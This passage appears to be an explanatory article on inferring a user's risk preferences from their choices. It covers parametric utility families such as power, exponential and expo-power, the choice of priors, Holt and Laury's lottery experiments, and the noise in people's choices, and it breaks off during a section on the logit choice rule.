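# Learning a User's Utility Function When Its Form Is Known and Its Parameters Are Not

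## What does it mean to know the form of a utility function but not its parameters?

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to describe what people want and to predict what they will choose. An observer sees only the person's choices, not the numbers, and has to infer a function that would explain those choices. This is much easier if the observer can assume the function's general form in advance. For instance, if utility is assumed to be some power of the amount of money won, the observer only has to find out which power. In this problem, the *user* makes the choices, and the *learner*, who may be a person, a program or an assistant, infers the user's utility function from them.

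### Utility and gambles

A learner gets much of its information from choices that involve risk. A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a user's utility for a gain of x dollars is the square root of x, a ticket that pays $100 with probability one half, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A sure $36 has a utility of 6, so the user takes it, although the ticket pays $50 on average.

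This user values some sure sum below $36 exactly as much as the ticket. That sum is the ticket's certainty equivalent, which *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time, defines as u⁻¹(E[u(y)]), the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. The ticket's expected utility is 5 and the square root of 25 is 5, so its certainty equivalent is $25. The user accepts any larger sure sum in place of the ticket and turns down any smaller one.

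A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s provides the case for averaging utilities in this way. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the theorem assumes four conditions on preferences over gambles. The user can compare any two gambles (completeness). If the user finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then the user finds A at least as good as C (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in the user's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged (independence). If a user's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function u whose expected value is always higher for the gamble the user prefers, even if the user has never thought of u or calculated anything.

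Many functions satisfy the theorem for the same user, because adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number leaves every predicted choice the same. Suppose 4u + 1 replaces the square-root function u. The sure $36 now has a utility of 25, and the ticket has a utility of 41 or 1, which averages 21, so the user still takes the money. Squaring u instead gives the sure sum a utility of 36 and the ticket an average of 50, so the predicted choice changes to the ticket. The learner can therefore set the zero and unit of utility at will, say with 0 for winning nothing and 1 for winning $100, but must learn the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes from the user's choices. For the same reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's without further assumptions.

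### What the learner knows at the start

Sometimes the learner already knows the whole utility function, including its parameters. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, De Oliveira and Lamba (2025) begin with an analyst who knows what every course of action would be worth to an agent, but not what the agent believed or learned along the way. They ask whether any beliefs could justify what the agent did.

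In one of their examples, the analyst knows the formula for a firm's payoffs except for one number. The firm can bet on one of two technologies now, or wait and bet later. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. Waiting multiplies either payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which the firm knows and the analyst does not. The analyst sees the firm wait. If the firm had tossed a coin and bet at once, its expected payoff would have been 4, whichever technology was better. By waiting, it can get at most 5δ. Waiting was therefore reasonable only if δ is at least 4/5, so the analyst gets a lower bound on δ from a single choice.

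In other cases the learner knows only general properties of the utility function, not its formula. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, start from all increasing, concave utility functions on an interval, with a cap on their steepness. Under a concave function, each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Concavity alone determines some choices. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, use the standard result that under any concave utility function, a gamble has at least as much expected utility as any riskier version with the same average payoff. So no user with such a function would prefer the ticket to a sure $50, but concavity doesn't determine whether they would prefer it to a sure $40.

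A learner who knows the form of a utility function but not its parameters has a parametric family, which is a set of utility functions that share one formula and differ only in a few numbers. The learner has to find those numbers, as in the example of the firm's discount factor.

Knowing the formula can let a learner predict a choice that it could not predict from the function's general shape alone. Suppose a user is exactly indifferent between $25 and a ticket with a 50% chance of $100. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, then $25 must have utility 0.5. The user now chooses between a sure $60 and an 80% chance of $100, which has an expected utility of 0.8. A learner who assumes only that the utility function is increasing and concave can place the utility of $60 anywhere from about 0.73 to 1, so it cannot tell which option the user will choose. A learner who assumes a power function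 can infer that the exponent is one half, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The utility of $60 is then the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77, so the learner predicts that the user will gamble.

### The problem in symbols

The utility of outcome x is u(x; θ), where θ stands for the parameters and may be one number or several. Θ is the set of values of θ that the learner regards as possible. The user's θ is in Θ and stays the same while the learner watches. The learner observes a series of the user's choices and the menu of options for each one.

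A choice rule has to link utility to behaviour. On the strictest rule the user always picks the option with the higher expected utility. Real answers are rarely so tidy. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, call a set of answers noise-free if all of them agree with one underlying function, and noisy otherwise. They also cite evidence that people tend to construct their preferences during the questioning, in which case a "true" utility function is at best an approximation. A common way to allow for noise is the logit rule, under which the user picks option X over option Y with probability

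P(X over Y) = exp(β U(X)) / [exp(β U(X)) + exp(β U(Y))].

Here U(X) is the expected utility of X under θ, and β is the choice precision. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and when β is large the user almost always picks the better option. As Sung and Wincelberg describe it, the analyst in practice chooses one functional form for utility and another for the noise, so "knowing the form" covers two assumptions.

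Under this rule, a value of β has meaning only once the learner has fixed the unit of utility, because rescaling utility changes the predicted choice probabilities unless β is rescaled to match. With β = 1, the square-root user takes the $36 over the ticket with probability 0.73, since the two options differ by one unit of utility. Replacing u by 4u + 1 widens the difference to four units and raises the probability to 0.98, unless the learner also divides β by four.

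The learner expresses uncertainty about θ as probabilities. The prior, P(θ), is the learner's belief in each possible value before seeing a choice. The likelihood, P(c | θ), is the probability of the observed choice c if θ were the true value, and it comes from the choice rule. The posterior, P(θ | c), is the learner's belief after the choice. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′) P(θ′),

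where the sum runs over every value θ′ in Θ, and becomes an integral if θ can vary continuously. Values that made the choice likely gain probability, and values that made it unlikely lose it. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next choice. To predict a choice that the user has not yet made, the learner works out its probability under each θ and averages the results, with the posterior as weights.

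Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum build a model from these same parts in *Learning Structured Preferences*, a psychological study of how people infer each other's preferences. Their model has a utility formula with one unknown weight, a prior over that weight, and the logit rule with its precision set at 15.

The running example is the simplest money version, in which a user's utility for a gain of x dollars is u(x) = x^a, where a is some positive number. The learner knows this formula but not a, and sees whether the user chooses a sure sum s or the ticket with its 50% chance of $100. The sure sum has a utility of s^a and the ticket an expected utility of 0.5 × 100^a. These are equal when s is 100 × 0.5^(1/a) dollars, which is the ticket's certainty equivalent. It comes to $25 if a is 0.5, about $42 if a is 0.8, $50 if a is 1 and about $71 if a is 2. If the user takes a sure $40 over the ticket,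 that choice fits an exponent of 0.5 but not 0.8. *State Dependent Valuation*, a study of how deprivation affects risk-taking, used this set-up with real subjects, fitting a power function with a free exponent to their choices between a sure reward and a lottery.

### Where the problem arose

Decision analysts, who help clients choose under uncertainty, need to know a client's utility function before they can recommend anything. Gu and colleagues divide the work into elicitation, in which the client answers questions about gambles, and estimation, in which the analyst usually fits an exponential or power function to the answers or connects them with straight lines. The analyst rarely has many answers, because questioning is a burden and people answer less reliably as it goes on, so a formula with only one or two unknown parameters is appealing.

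Econometricians, by contrast, worked with many people and a few choices from each. According to *Economic Choices* (McFadden, 2000), economists who applied their theory to data before the 1960s mostly used totals for whole markets or nations, and explained them by the behaviour of one representative agent. Daniel McFadden studied individual choices among separate alternatives. In Access Magazine, he credits earlier work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, and describes a population with varied tastes, in which the attributes of each option, such as its cost, determine how many people switch to it. The resulting method, conditional logit analysis, dates from the 1970s and helped to predict how many people would use public transport, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's page *Daniel L. McFadden*.

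Computer scientists took up the problem for programs that advise a single person. Chajewska and Koller (2013) treat that person's utilities as random variables, so a program can calculate whether another question is worth asking. They consider utilities harder to acquire than probabilities. Experts can estimate the probability of a disease, but no expert knows what a particular patient wants, and the next patient may want something else.

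In all of these fields, an assumed form lets the learner predict choices that nobody has observed. Bergen and colleagues give an example that involves no gambling. Last year John chose a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four days on the beach and two on a cruise, at the same price. This year he can have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on the cruise. Suppose that his utility is A^α × B^(1−α), where A and B are the days on the beach and on the cruise, and that he always picks the better package. Last year's choice requires α to be below about 0.71, and five days of each is the better package this year for any α below about 0.66, so the first choice nearly determines the second even though the quantities are quite different.

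If the formula is wrong, the prediction may be wrong too, and learners seldom know for certain that the formula is right. Bergen and colleagues gave their model the formula they thought right for each story, without trying to explain how an observer would arrive at it, and compared the model with the judgments of 480 online participants. In two of the three stories written for John's formula, a weighted sum of the two goods matched those judgments better than John's formula did. *State Dependent Valuation* uses a power function because it is simple, is widely used and closely fits the choices in the study. Those are good reasons to try a formula, but another formula might have fitted the same choices nearly as well and given different predictions for larger sums.

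## Which families are used, and what do an exponent or a bound say about the user?

Decision analysts usually fit a power or exponential function to a client's answers, and each has one parameter for the client's attitude to risk. The two functions can give similar values for small gambles but very different values for large ones, so the choice of family matters most for large gambles, where the learner has the least data.

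### Power utility

With u(x) = x^a and an exponent of 1, the user ranks gambles by their average payoff. An exponent below 1 means that the user turns down some gambles for a sure sum smaller than their average payoff, and an exponent above 1 means that the user turns down some sure sums for a gamble with a smaller average payoff. Economists usually write the family as x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r = 1 − a is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, so the square-root user has r = 0.5. This version also covers users with r of 1 or more. When r is above 1, the exponent is negative, and dividing by 1 − r, which is also negative, keeps utility rising with x. At r = 1 the formula is undefined and ln x takes its place. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, justifies this choice by showing that if every curve is rescaled to pass through the same two points,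 the power curves approach the logarithm as the exponent approaches zero from either side.

Under power utility, multiplying all the stakes by the same number leaves every choice unchanged. A user with square-root utility, for example, values a 50% chance of $100 at $25 and a 50% chance of $1,000 at $250. No other functions have this property, as Wakker points out, so the family suits only users whose choices don't depend on the scale of the stakes. The property also means that the exponent has no unit and is the same whether the learner counts in dollars or cents.

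The exponent depends on what the learner counts as zero. In one of Wakker's examples, a user with an exponent of 0.94 faces an even chance of $200 or $400 and values it at $299, which is $1 less than its average. If the learner measures total wealth instead of gains, and adds savings of $100,000 to both outcomes, the exponent has to be about −19 to produce the same $1 discount.

The two exponents describe the same caution because they give about the same absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), which for a power function equals (1 − a)/x. The discount on a small gamble is roughly half the gamble's variance times this number. Here the variance is 10,000 and absolute risk aversion is about 0.0002 in both cases, so the discount is about $1. Wakker uses the same reasoning to reconcile two sets of findings. In experiments with prizes of up to about $200, exponents between 0 and 1 usually fit best,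 while in macroeconomics and finance, where the sums are far larger, a common value of r is 2, which is an exponent of −1. We can therefore learn little about a user from an exponent without also knowing the zero point and the range of sums used to estimate it.

### Exponential utility

The exponential family is u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/c). Decision analysts call c the risk tolerance, and a user with a larger c values a gamble closer to its average payoff. Absolute risk aversion is 1/c at every x, so adding the same sum to every outcome leaves all choices unchanged, and a learner using this family doesn't need to know the user's savings. Because c is an amount of money, its value must be given with a unit.

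A user with exponential utility and c = $100 values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. A user with power utility and an exponent of 0.72 gives the same answer, so this question cannot distinguish them. If the prize rises to $1,000, the user with power utility values the chance at about $380, and the user with exponential utility values it at only about $69. The exponential user's value would stay near $69 however large the prize became.

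### A family that contains both patterns

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, compared the two patterns using real money. Their subjects made ten choices between a safe option that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both options, the probability of the higher payoff rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would pick the safe option four times and then switch, but the subjects picked it 5.2 times on average. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 and 90 and paid them in cash, the average number of safe choices rose to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2.

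Power utility predicts no change in the number of safe choices, because only the scale of the stakes differs. Exponential utility predicts far too large a change, because multiplying the stakes by 20 has the same effect as dividing c by 20. A c of $5 yields five safe choices at the original stakes, which is about right, but nine at 20 times those stakes. Nearly all of the treatments began with the small stakes, so practice might have played a part, as Holt and Laury acknowledge in their follow-up paper. But in the sessions with 20-fold payoffs, subjects went back to about 5.3 safe choices when they returned to the small stakes at the end, which suggests that the size of the stakes caused most of the change. Multiplying hypothetical payoffs had almost no effect, so a learner that asks only about hypothetical payoffs may underestimate the user's caution about large real ones.

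Holt and Laury fitted a two-parameter family that Saha (1993), in *Expo-Power Utility*, had proposed:

u(x) = [1 − exp(−k x^(1−r))] / k.

As k approaches zero, this becomes a power function with exponent 1 − r, and at r = 0 it is an exponential function with c = 1/k. Relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by x, equals r + k(1 − r)x^(1−r). When k is positive and r is between 0 and 1, relative risk aversion rises with x while absolute risk aversion falls. The estimates were r = 0.269 and k = 0.029, with x in dollars, so relative risk aversion is about 0.30 at $2 and 1.29 at $200. With one more parameter for noise, the function came close to the average choices at all four scales. Because those averages are over everyone in the experiment, the function may not fit any individual participant.

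Hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA) utility combines the two patterns in another way, by making the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion a straight line, p + qx. Setting p to zero gives the power family, and setting q to zero gives the exponential. Meyer (2007), in *Representing Risk Preferences in Expected Utility Based Decision Models*, reviews the families that economists have proposed since the 1960s and finds that each gain in flexibility has meant some loss of simplicity. A learner using a more flexible family has another number to infer from the same few choices.

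### Several attributes

Many options differ in more than one respect. Gu and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to check whether the user's preferences allow the utility function to be split into separate functions for each attribute, and then to add or multiply these. The additive version is a weighted sum:

U(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁u₁(x₁) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ),

where each uᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of its attribute to 1 for the best, and the weights are positive and add up to 1.

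Suppose a user is choosing a flat. Sizes run from 30 to 80 square metres and commutes from 60 minutes down to 10. Utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 over each range, with weight w on size and 1 − w on commute. The user prefers 55 square metres with a 40-minute commute to 45 square metres with a 20-minute one. The preferred flat has utility 0.5w + 0.4(1 − w) and the other has 0.3w + 0.8(1 − w), so w must be above 2/3. This means the user would accept more than two extra minutes of travel for an extra square metre.

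The value of a weight depends on the range that the learner chose, so the weight alone does not measure how important an attribute is to the user. If the list included flats of up to 130 square metres, a user who trades one square metre for exactly two minutes would have a weight of 0.8 on size instead of 2/3, with no change in taste. The rate of exchange between the attributes would stay the same.

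A weighted sum also implies a prediction about how the user responds to risk. Suppose one coin toss gives either the flat that is best on both size and commute or the one that is worst on both, while another gives either a large flat with a long commute or a small flat with a short one. Under a weighted sum, each toss has an expected utility of one half, whatever the weights, so the user should be indifferent between them. Someone who dreads ending up with the worst of everything would prefer the second toss, a preference that a multiplicative form can represent but a weighted sum cannot.

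### Three meanings of "bound"

People use "bound" to mean a point at which a user stops wanting more, a ceiling on a utility function's value, or a limit on the parameter values a learner considers.

The *satiation point*, b, is the level above which more adds no utility. The simplest family with a satiation point is u(x) = min(x, b), in which every dollar up to b counts equally. Suppose the user prefers a 50% chance of $1,000 to a sure $40. If b were $40 or less, the sure sum would have utility b and the gamble only b/2, so the user would have taken the sure sum. If b is between $40 and $1,000, the gamble has utility b/2, which exceeds 40 only if b is above $80. The choice therefore shows that b is above $80, but not whether it is $81 or $10,000.

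The learner can test for higher satiation points by raising the sure sum. If the sure sum is $150 instead of $40, the dividing line moves to $300, so a user who takes the money has a satiation point of $300 or less. A learner whose family left out satiation could mistake this choice for strong risk aversion.

Questions with small stakes, by contrast, may reveal nothing about b. Say the learner is considering $200, $500 and $1,000 as possible satiation points, and offers a sure $60 or a 50% chance of $150. Utility is linear up to $150 under all three candidates, so all three predict that the user will take the gamble, which pays $75 on average. Asking more questions with stakes this small would not change the learner's beliefs about b.

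The *upper bound of utility* is a value that utility approaches but never exceeds. Under u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/c), the bound is 1, but the user has no satiation point and always prefers more money to less. The height of the bound is a convention, because multiplying the function by 10 would raise the bound to 10 without changing any of the user's choices.

Once the learner sets the utility of winning nothing at zero, however, the ratio of the bound to the utility of a particular sum is a fact about the user. With c = 100, the utility of $100 is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63 of the bound. A chance p of any prize is worth less than p, since no prize has a utility of 1. This user therefore prefers a sure $100 to any prize, however large, offered at a probability below about 63%. At a probability of 70%, a prize of about $233 is enough to match the sure $100. With c = 1,000, the utility of $100 is only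 about 0.095, so the user would accept a 10% chance of a large enough prize instead.

Power functions with a positive exponent have no upper bound, so a user with such a function would give up $100 for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Power functions with a negative exponent are bounded above. In Wakker's example, u(x) = 1 − 1/x, a sure $2 has a utility of 0.5. An even chance of $1 or a huge prize has an expected utility below 0.5, because $1 has a utility of 0 and no prize reaches 1, so the user always takes the $2. The same function predicts that the user would prefer a sure two cents to an even chance of one cent or a million dollars, a choice few people would make. Functions with negative exponents become extreme near zero, and Wakker advises care with them unless the outcomes are well away from zero.

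The range of parameter values is the learner's choice and doesn't describe the user, but it can spoil the results. Wakker constructs an example in which a person faces gambles between living 50 more years and living 10. The person values a 75% chance of the longer life at 29 years for certain, a 50% chance at 19 and a 25% chance at 13.5. A researcher who tries only positive exponents finds that the fit keeps improving as the exponent shrinks towards zero, but the predictions never fall below 33.44, 22.36 and 14.95 years, so the squared errors add up to at least 33.09. An exponential function reduces that total to 1.16, so the researcher rejects the power family, even though a power function with an exponent of −0.52 would have reduced it to 0.01. Wakker reports having seen several attempts to fit power functions fail for this reason. A learner can detect the problem by checking whether the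 best estimate is at the edge of the range.

### Even spacing in a parameter is uneven in behaviour

A learner who cannot consider every exponent might try a few evenly spaced ones. For the ticket with a 50% chance of $100, exponents of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give certainty equivalents of $6.25, $25, about $39.70 and $50. The certainty equivalent rises by almost $19 between the first two exponents but by only about $10 between the last two. To space the certainty equivalents evenly instead, at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, the learner would need exponents of about 0.30, 0.43, 0.58, 0.76 and 1.

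In the exponential family, the effect of changing c is more uneven. The ticket's certainty equivalent rises from about $7 to $38 as c goes from $10 to $100, but only to about $49 as c goes from $100 to $1,000. A learner who spaced values of c evenly from $10 to $1,000 would put about nine tenths of them above $100, where behaviour changes little. It would do better to space the same number of values by roughly equal ratios, such as $10, $30, $100, $300 and $1,000. Even spacing works well for the satiation family, because the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $1,000 is b/2 for any b up to $1,000.

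The same problem affects priors. Suppose one learner assigns equal probability to every exponent between 0 and 1, and another assigns equal probability to every certainty equivalent for the ticket between $0 and $50. Both give a probability of one half to a certainty equivalent below $25, but the first gives about 15% to one below $1, and the second only 2%. The first prior therefore gives substantial probability, perhaps unintentionally, to users who would trade an even chance of $100 for a dollar.

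A flat prior over certainty equivalents isn't neutral either, because a prior that is flat for one gamble can be steeply sloped for another. For a 10% chance of $100, the second learner's prior allows certainty equivalents from $0 to $10 but puts half of the probability below $1. The learner therefore has to decide which predictions should look reasonable.

### How learners choose a range and a prior

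Researchers usually start from earlier data when choosing a range of exponents. In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,000 American adults and used a uniform prior on exponents from 0.2 to 1.7, chosen to cover estimates from 120 students in two earlier experiments. For the ticket, this range allows certainty equivalents from about $3 to $67. Excluding negative exponents is reasonable because every gamble question behind these estimates included a payoff of zero, to which a negative exponent assigns a utility of minus infinity.

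Students may not resemble the people the learner meets next. The same survey estimated how heavily each person weighs losses against gains, with 1 meaning equally. The median was 0.98 in the general population, compared with 1.99 in earlier student and laboratory samples measured by the same method. A prior fitted tightly around the typical student would have hidden this difference, but the survey's prior on this weight ran from 0 to 4.6. Chapman and colleagues also note that a researcher can reanalyse the recorded choices under another prior, although the questions will no longer be the best ones for it.

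A prior can also favour some values without excluding any. Bland's textbook chapter *Application: Estimating risk preferences* lets r be any real number but gives it a normal prior with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.36, which roughly matches Holt and Laury's estimates. Choice precision has to be positive, because a negative value would mean that the user tends to pick the worse option, so Bland puts a normal prior on its logarithm. Bland then checks what these priors imply about behaviour by drawing 10,000 pairs of values and calculating how likely each simulated user is to choose an even chance of $10 or $80 over a sure $45.

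Such a check can expose a prior that only looks cautious. Someone who wanted the prior to have little influence might make the standard deviation of r ten times as large. About three quarters of the probability would then fall below −0.95 or above 1.37, in the two most extreme of Holt and Laury's categories, which together held about 2% of the choice patterns at their original stakes. With only a few choices to learn from, the learner would start from the belief that the user is probably either a reckless gambler or someone who avoids nearly all risk.

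Other people's choices can supply the whole prior. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, analysed 80 choices from each of 111 subjects, with a model that also allowed people to distort probabilities. They assumed that each person's r comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. In this approach, called a hierarchical model, everyone's choices together determine the distribution, which then serves as the prior for each individual. The standard alternative, maximum likelihood, looks for the single set of parameter values that makes one person's choices most probable. It failed to produce an estimate for 31 of the subjects, while the hierarchical model gave a posterior for all 111. Estimates of r from only 20 randomly chosen answers per person still had a correlation of about 0.8 with those from all 80.

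A hierarchical prior pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly for people whose choices provide little information. For six subjects, maximum likelihood gave a risk-seeking utility function, while the hierarchical estimate gave a risk-averse one. The prior may have corrected for noise in these cases or erased a real difference, and the estimates alone are not enough to tell which.

One remedy is to model several kinds of user instead of a single average. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller learn a prior from a database of partly completed utility functions, treating the population as a mixture of groups, each with its own normal distribution. They also use the database to find ways to split the utility function into sums of simpler parts. Using both the prior and these decompositions, they needed far fewer questions to estimate utilities for decisions about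 prenatal diagnosis. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, set in the same medical domain, Chajewska and Getoor (2013) sort earlier patients' utility functions into clusters and ask a new patient only enough questions to identify the right cluster. This spares the patient a long interview, but it works only if earlier patients included people with similar preferences, and the database in their test was small.

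## How does each choice narrow down the parameters?

The learner starts with a range of parameter values and uses the user's choices to shrink it. This is simplest when the user always picks the option with the higher expected utility, because a single choice then rules out every value on one side of a dividing line.

### When the user never errs

The dividing line is the parameter value at which the user would be indifferent. For the ticket with a 50% chance of $100, a user is indifferent to a sure sum of s dollars when the exponent is

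a* = ln 2 / ln(100/s).

When the sure amount is $30, a user with an exponent below about 0.58 takes the money and a user with a larger exponent takes the ticket, so taking the money shows that the exponent is below that value. Each further choice gives another upper or lower bound, and the exponent must lie between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

The learner can shrink this interval quickly by always offering the midpoint of the remaining range of certainty equivalents. Suppose the user's exponent is 0.65, so that the ticket is worth $34.42 to them.

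| Sure sum offered | User's choice | Certainty equivalents left | Exponents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | sure sum | $0 to $50 | 0 to 1 |
| $25 | ticket | $25 to $50 | 0.50 to 1 |
| $37.50 | sure sum | $25 to $37.50 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| $31.25 | ticket | $31.25 to $37.50 | 0.60 to 0.71 |

Each answer halves the range of certainty equivalents, so ten answers reduce it from $100 to less than ten cents. A fixed list would have to include about 1,000 sums to reach the same precision.

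With several parameters, each choice cuts a region instead of an interval. Say a user weighs the size, commute and quietness of a flat, with positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. One flat scores 0.2 more than another on size and 0.4 less on commute, and the two are equally quiet. If the user prefers the first flat, then 0.2w₁ > 0.4w₂, so w₁ is more than twice w₂, which leaves one third of the possible combinations. The user then prefers a flat that scores 0.5 more on quietness to one that scores 0.25 more on size, so w₃ is more than half of w₁, and one sixth of the combinations remain.

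The weight on quietness could still be anything from 0.25 to 1. The two answers limit the weights jointly and leave a long, thin region of possible values, so the learner knows much more about some comparisons than about others. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) describes a line of research that uses such regions directly, either to generate the next question or to find the option with the best worst-case utility across the utility functions that remain possible. The region's boundaries are straight when expected utility is a weighted sum of the unknowns, as it is here. They are usually curved when an unknown exponent is combined with a second unknown.

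### Ten paired gambles

Holt and Laury's list works the same way, except that every subject answers every question. It offers ten choices between a safe option ($2.00 or $1.60) and a risky one ($3.85 or $0.10). After a subject completed the list, the experimenters picked one row at random and played out the chosen gamble for money.

A user with square-root utility has an r of 0.5. In row 6, where the higher payoff has a 60% chance, this user picks the safe option because its expected utility is 1.354, against 1.304 for the risky option. In row 7, the safe option's expected utility is 1.369 and the risky option's is 1.468, so the user switches. Each row has a value of r at which a user would be indifferent between the two options. These values increase down the list, and are about 0.41 for row 6 and 0.68 for row 7. Someone who makes six safe choices and then switches must therefore have an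 r between 0.41 and 0.68. The table gives the interval for each number of safe choices, with the share of subjects in it when the payoffs were real.

| Safe choices | r | Exponent (1 − r) | Share at original stakes | Share at 20 times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | above 1.95 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1.49 to 1.95 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 1.15 to 1.49 | 6% | 4% |
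| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.59 to 0.85 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 0.32 to 0.59 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 0.03 to 0.32 | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | −0.37 to 0.03 | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | below −0.37 | 1% | 6% |

About two thirds of the subjects made more than four safe choices at the original stakes, so they were averse to risk even when the most they could win was $3.85. Of the 150 subjects who faced real payoffs 20 times as large, 84 made more safe choices than before and 20 made fewer. At 90 times the original stakes, 6 of 18 subjects avoided any chance of the lowest payoff, $9, by switching to the risky option only in row 10, where its high payoff was certain.

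An interval such as 0.41 to 0.68 still allows very different valuations. Under power utility, a user whose parameter is in that interval could value the ticket with a 50% chance of $100 at anything from about $11 to $31.

If a user never erred, four questions that each split the remaining possibilities roughly in half would be enough to find the row where the user switches, since there are only ten possible switching points up to row 10. The remaining answers mainly serve as a check. A user who picks the safe option in row 10 turns down a sure $3.85 for a sure $2.00, which is inconsistent with any utility function that increases with money. Only two subjects did this, both with hypothetical payoffs.

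More often, people switch to the risky option and then go back. Of the 212 subjects, 28 did so in the first round at the original stakes and 14 did so in the final round. Fewer than a quarter of them went back more than once. Suppose someone picks the safe option in rows 1 to 5, the risky one in row 6, the safe one in row 7, and the risky one from row 8 on. The choice in row 6 requires an r below 0.41 and the choice in row 7 requires an r above 0.68, so no value of r fits both choices.

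Holt and Laury counted the safe choices. This person made six, the same number as someone with an r between 0.41 and 0.68. The count is a reasonable summary of the group, since dropping everyone who went back usually changed the average by less than 0.2 choices. It is less clearly right for an individual. If this person's r is between 0.41 and 0.68, they made two mistakes, in rows 6 and 7. If it is just below or just above that interval, they made only one. An r outside the interval would be the better explanation if every answer had the same small chance of being wrong. But if people err mostly when the options are nearly equal, two small mistakes can be more likely than one larger one, and the middle interval may be right. To choose between these explanations, the learner needs a rule for how often a user errs and on which questions.

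### How often people change their answers

Asking the same question twice can measure error without assuming any utility function. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, had 155 participants choose from each of 47 pairs of gambles four times, with no feedback on the outcomes. Any two answers by the same person to the same question matched 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people answered 72 questions twelve times over three days, and their answers matched 76.0% of the time. Repeating the questions in the same order made no difference, which suggests that the inconsistency came from the participants and not from the preceding question.

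Chen and Liu put average consistency at 75–85%, citing Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001). But Spicer and colleagues, who based their first set of gambles on Hey's, give the rate in Hey's experiment as 89.8%. The 75–85% range is a fair summary of the evidence because it fits Spicer and colleagues' own results and the 79% they quote for an experiment by Glöckner and Pachur. Hey may be the wrong source for it, though, and his rate isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from comparing each round only with the next, and people are more consistent over short gaps.

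If a user picks the better option with probability p each time, independently, two answers to the same question match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A matching rate of 80% then implies that p is about 0.89, so the user errs on about 11% of questions rather than 20%.

How often people repeat their answer also depends on the question. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, the rate was 80% for binary choices overall, but ranged from 75% to 88% between tasks. People contradict themselves more when the options are close in value. In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, subjects answered a series of halving questions, and 76% gave the same answer when the third was repeated. *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated a question from the end of the series, where subjects were very close to indifference, and 71% gave the same answer. Holt and Laury noticed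 that subjects working on paper often filled in the top and bottom of the list first, and that the choices they crossed out tended to be near their switching point.

This pattern limits the damage that errors do to the halving method. A wrong answer near the end moves the estimate only slightly. In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, values from a repeated series of choices with known probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original values. A wrong answer at the start is rarer but more harmful. If the user who values the ticket at $34.42 mistakenly turns down the sure $50, the learner discards every value below $50 and never offers a lower sum again. The user then takes every sum offered, and the estimate settles at $50.

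Practice can make people's choices more consistent, but it can also change which options they favor. Hey found that noise faded with repetition for some subjects and stayed high for others. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, participants contradicted themselves less as the rounds went on, but they also chose the gamble with the higher average payoff less often and the one less likely to give the worst outcome more often. A learner who relied only on the later answers would have less noisy data, but the data would describe a user who had become more cautious.

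Some reversals may not be errors, because a user who is indifferent between two options can choose either without making a mistake. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 subjects the same 15 menus of gambles five times and allowed them to avoid choosing at a small expected cost. In the last round, 40% made choices consistent with expected utility and strict preferences, nearly twice as many as in the first. When the analysis allowed for indifference, about a fifth were consistent with expected utility through all 75 decisions, and about half of these subjects revealed indifference between at least two gambles. However, indifference could be used to explain any contradiction, and Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a warning from 1959 that this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

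### The logit rule and choice precision

The logit rule makes errors most common when the options are nearly equal. For two options it can be written as

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(X) − U(Y)])),

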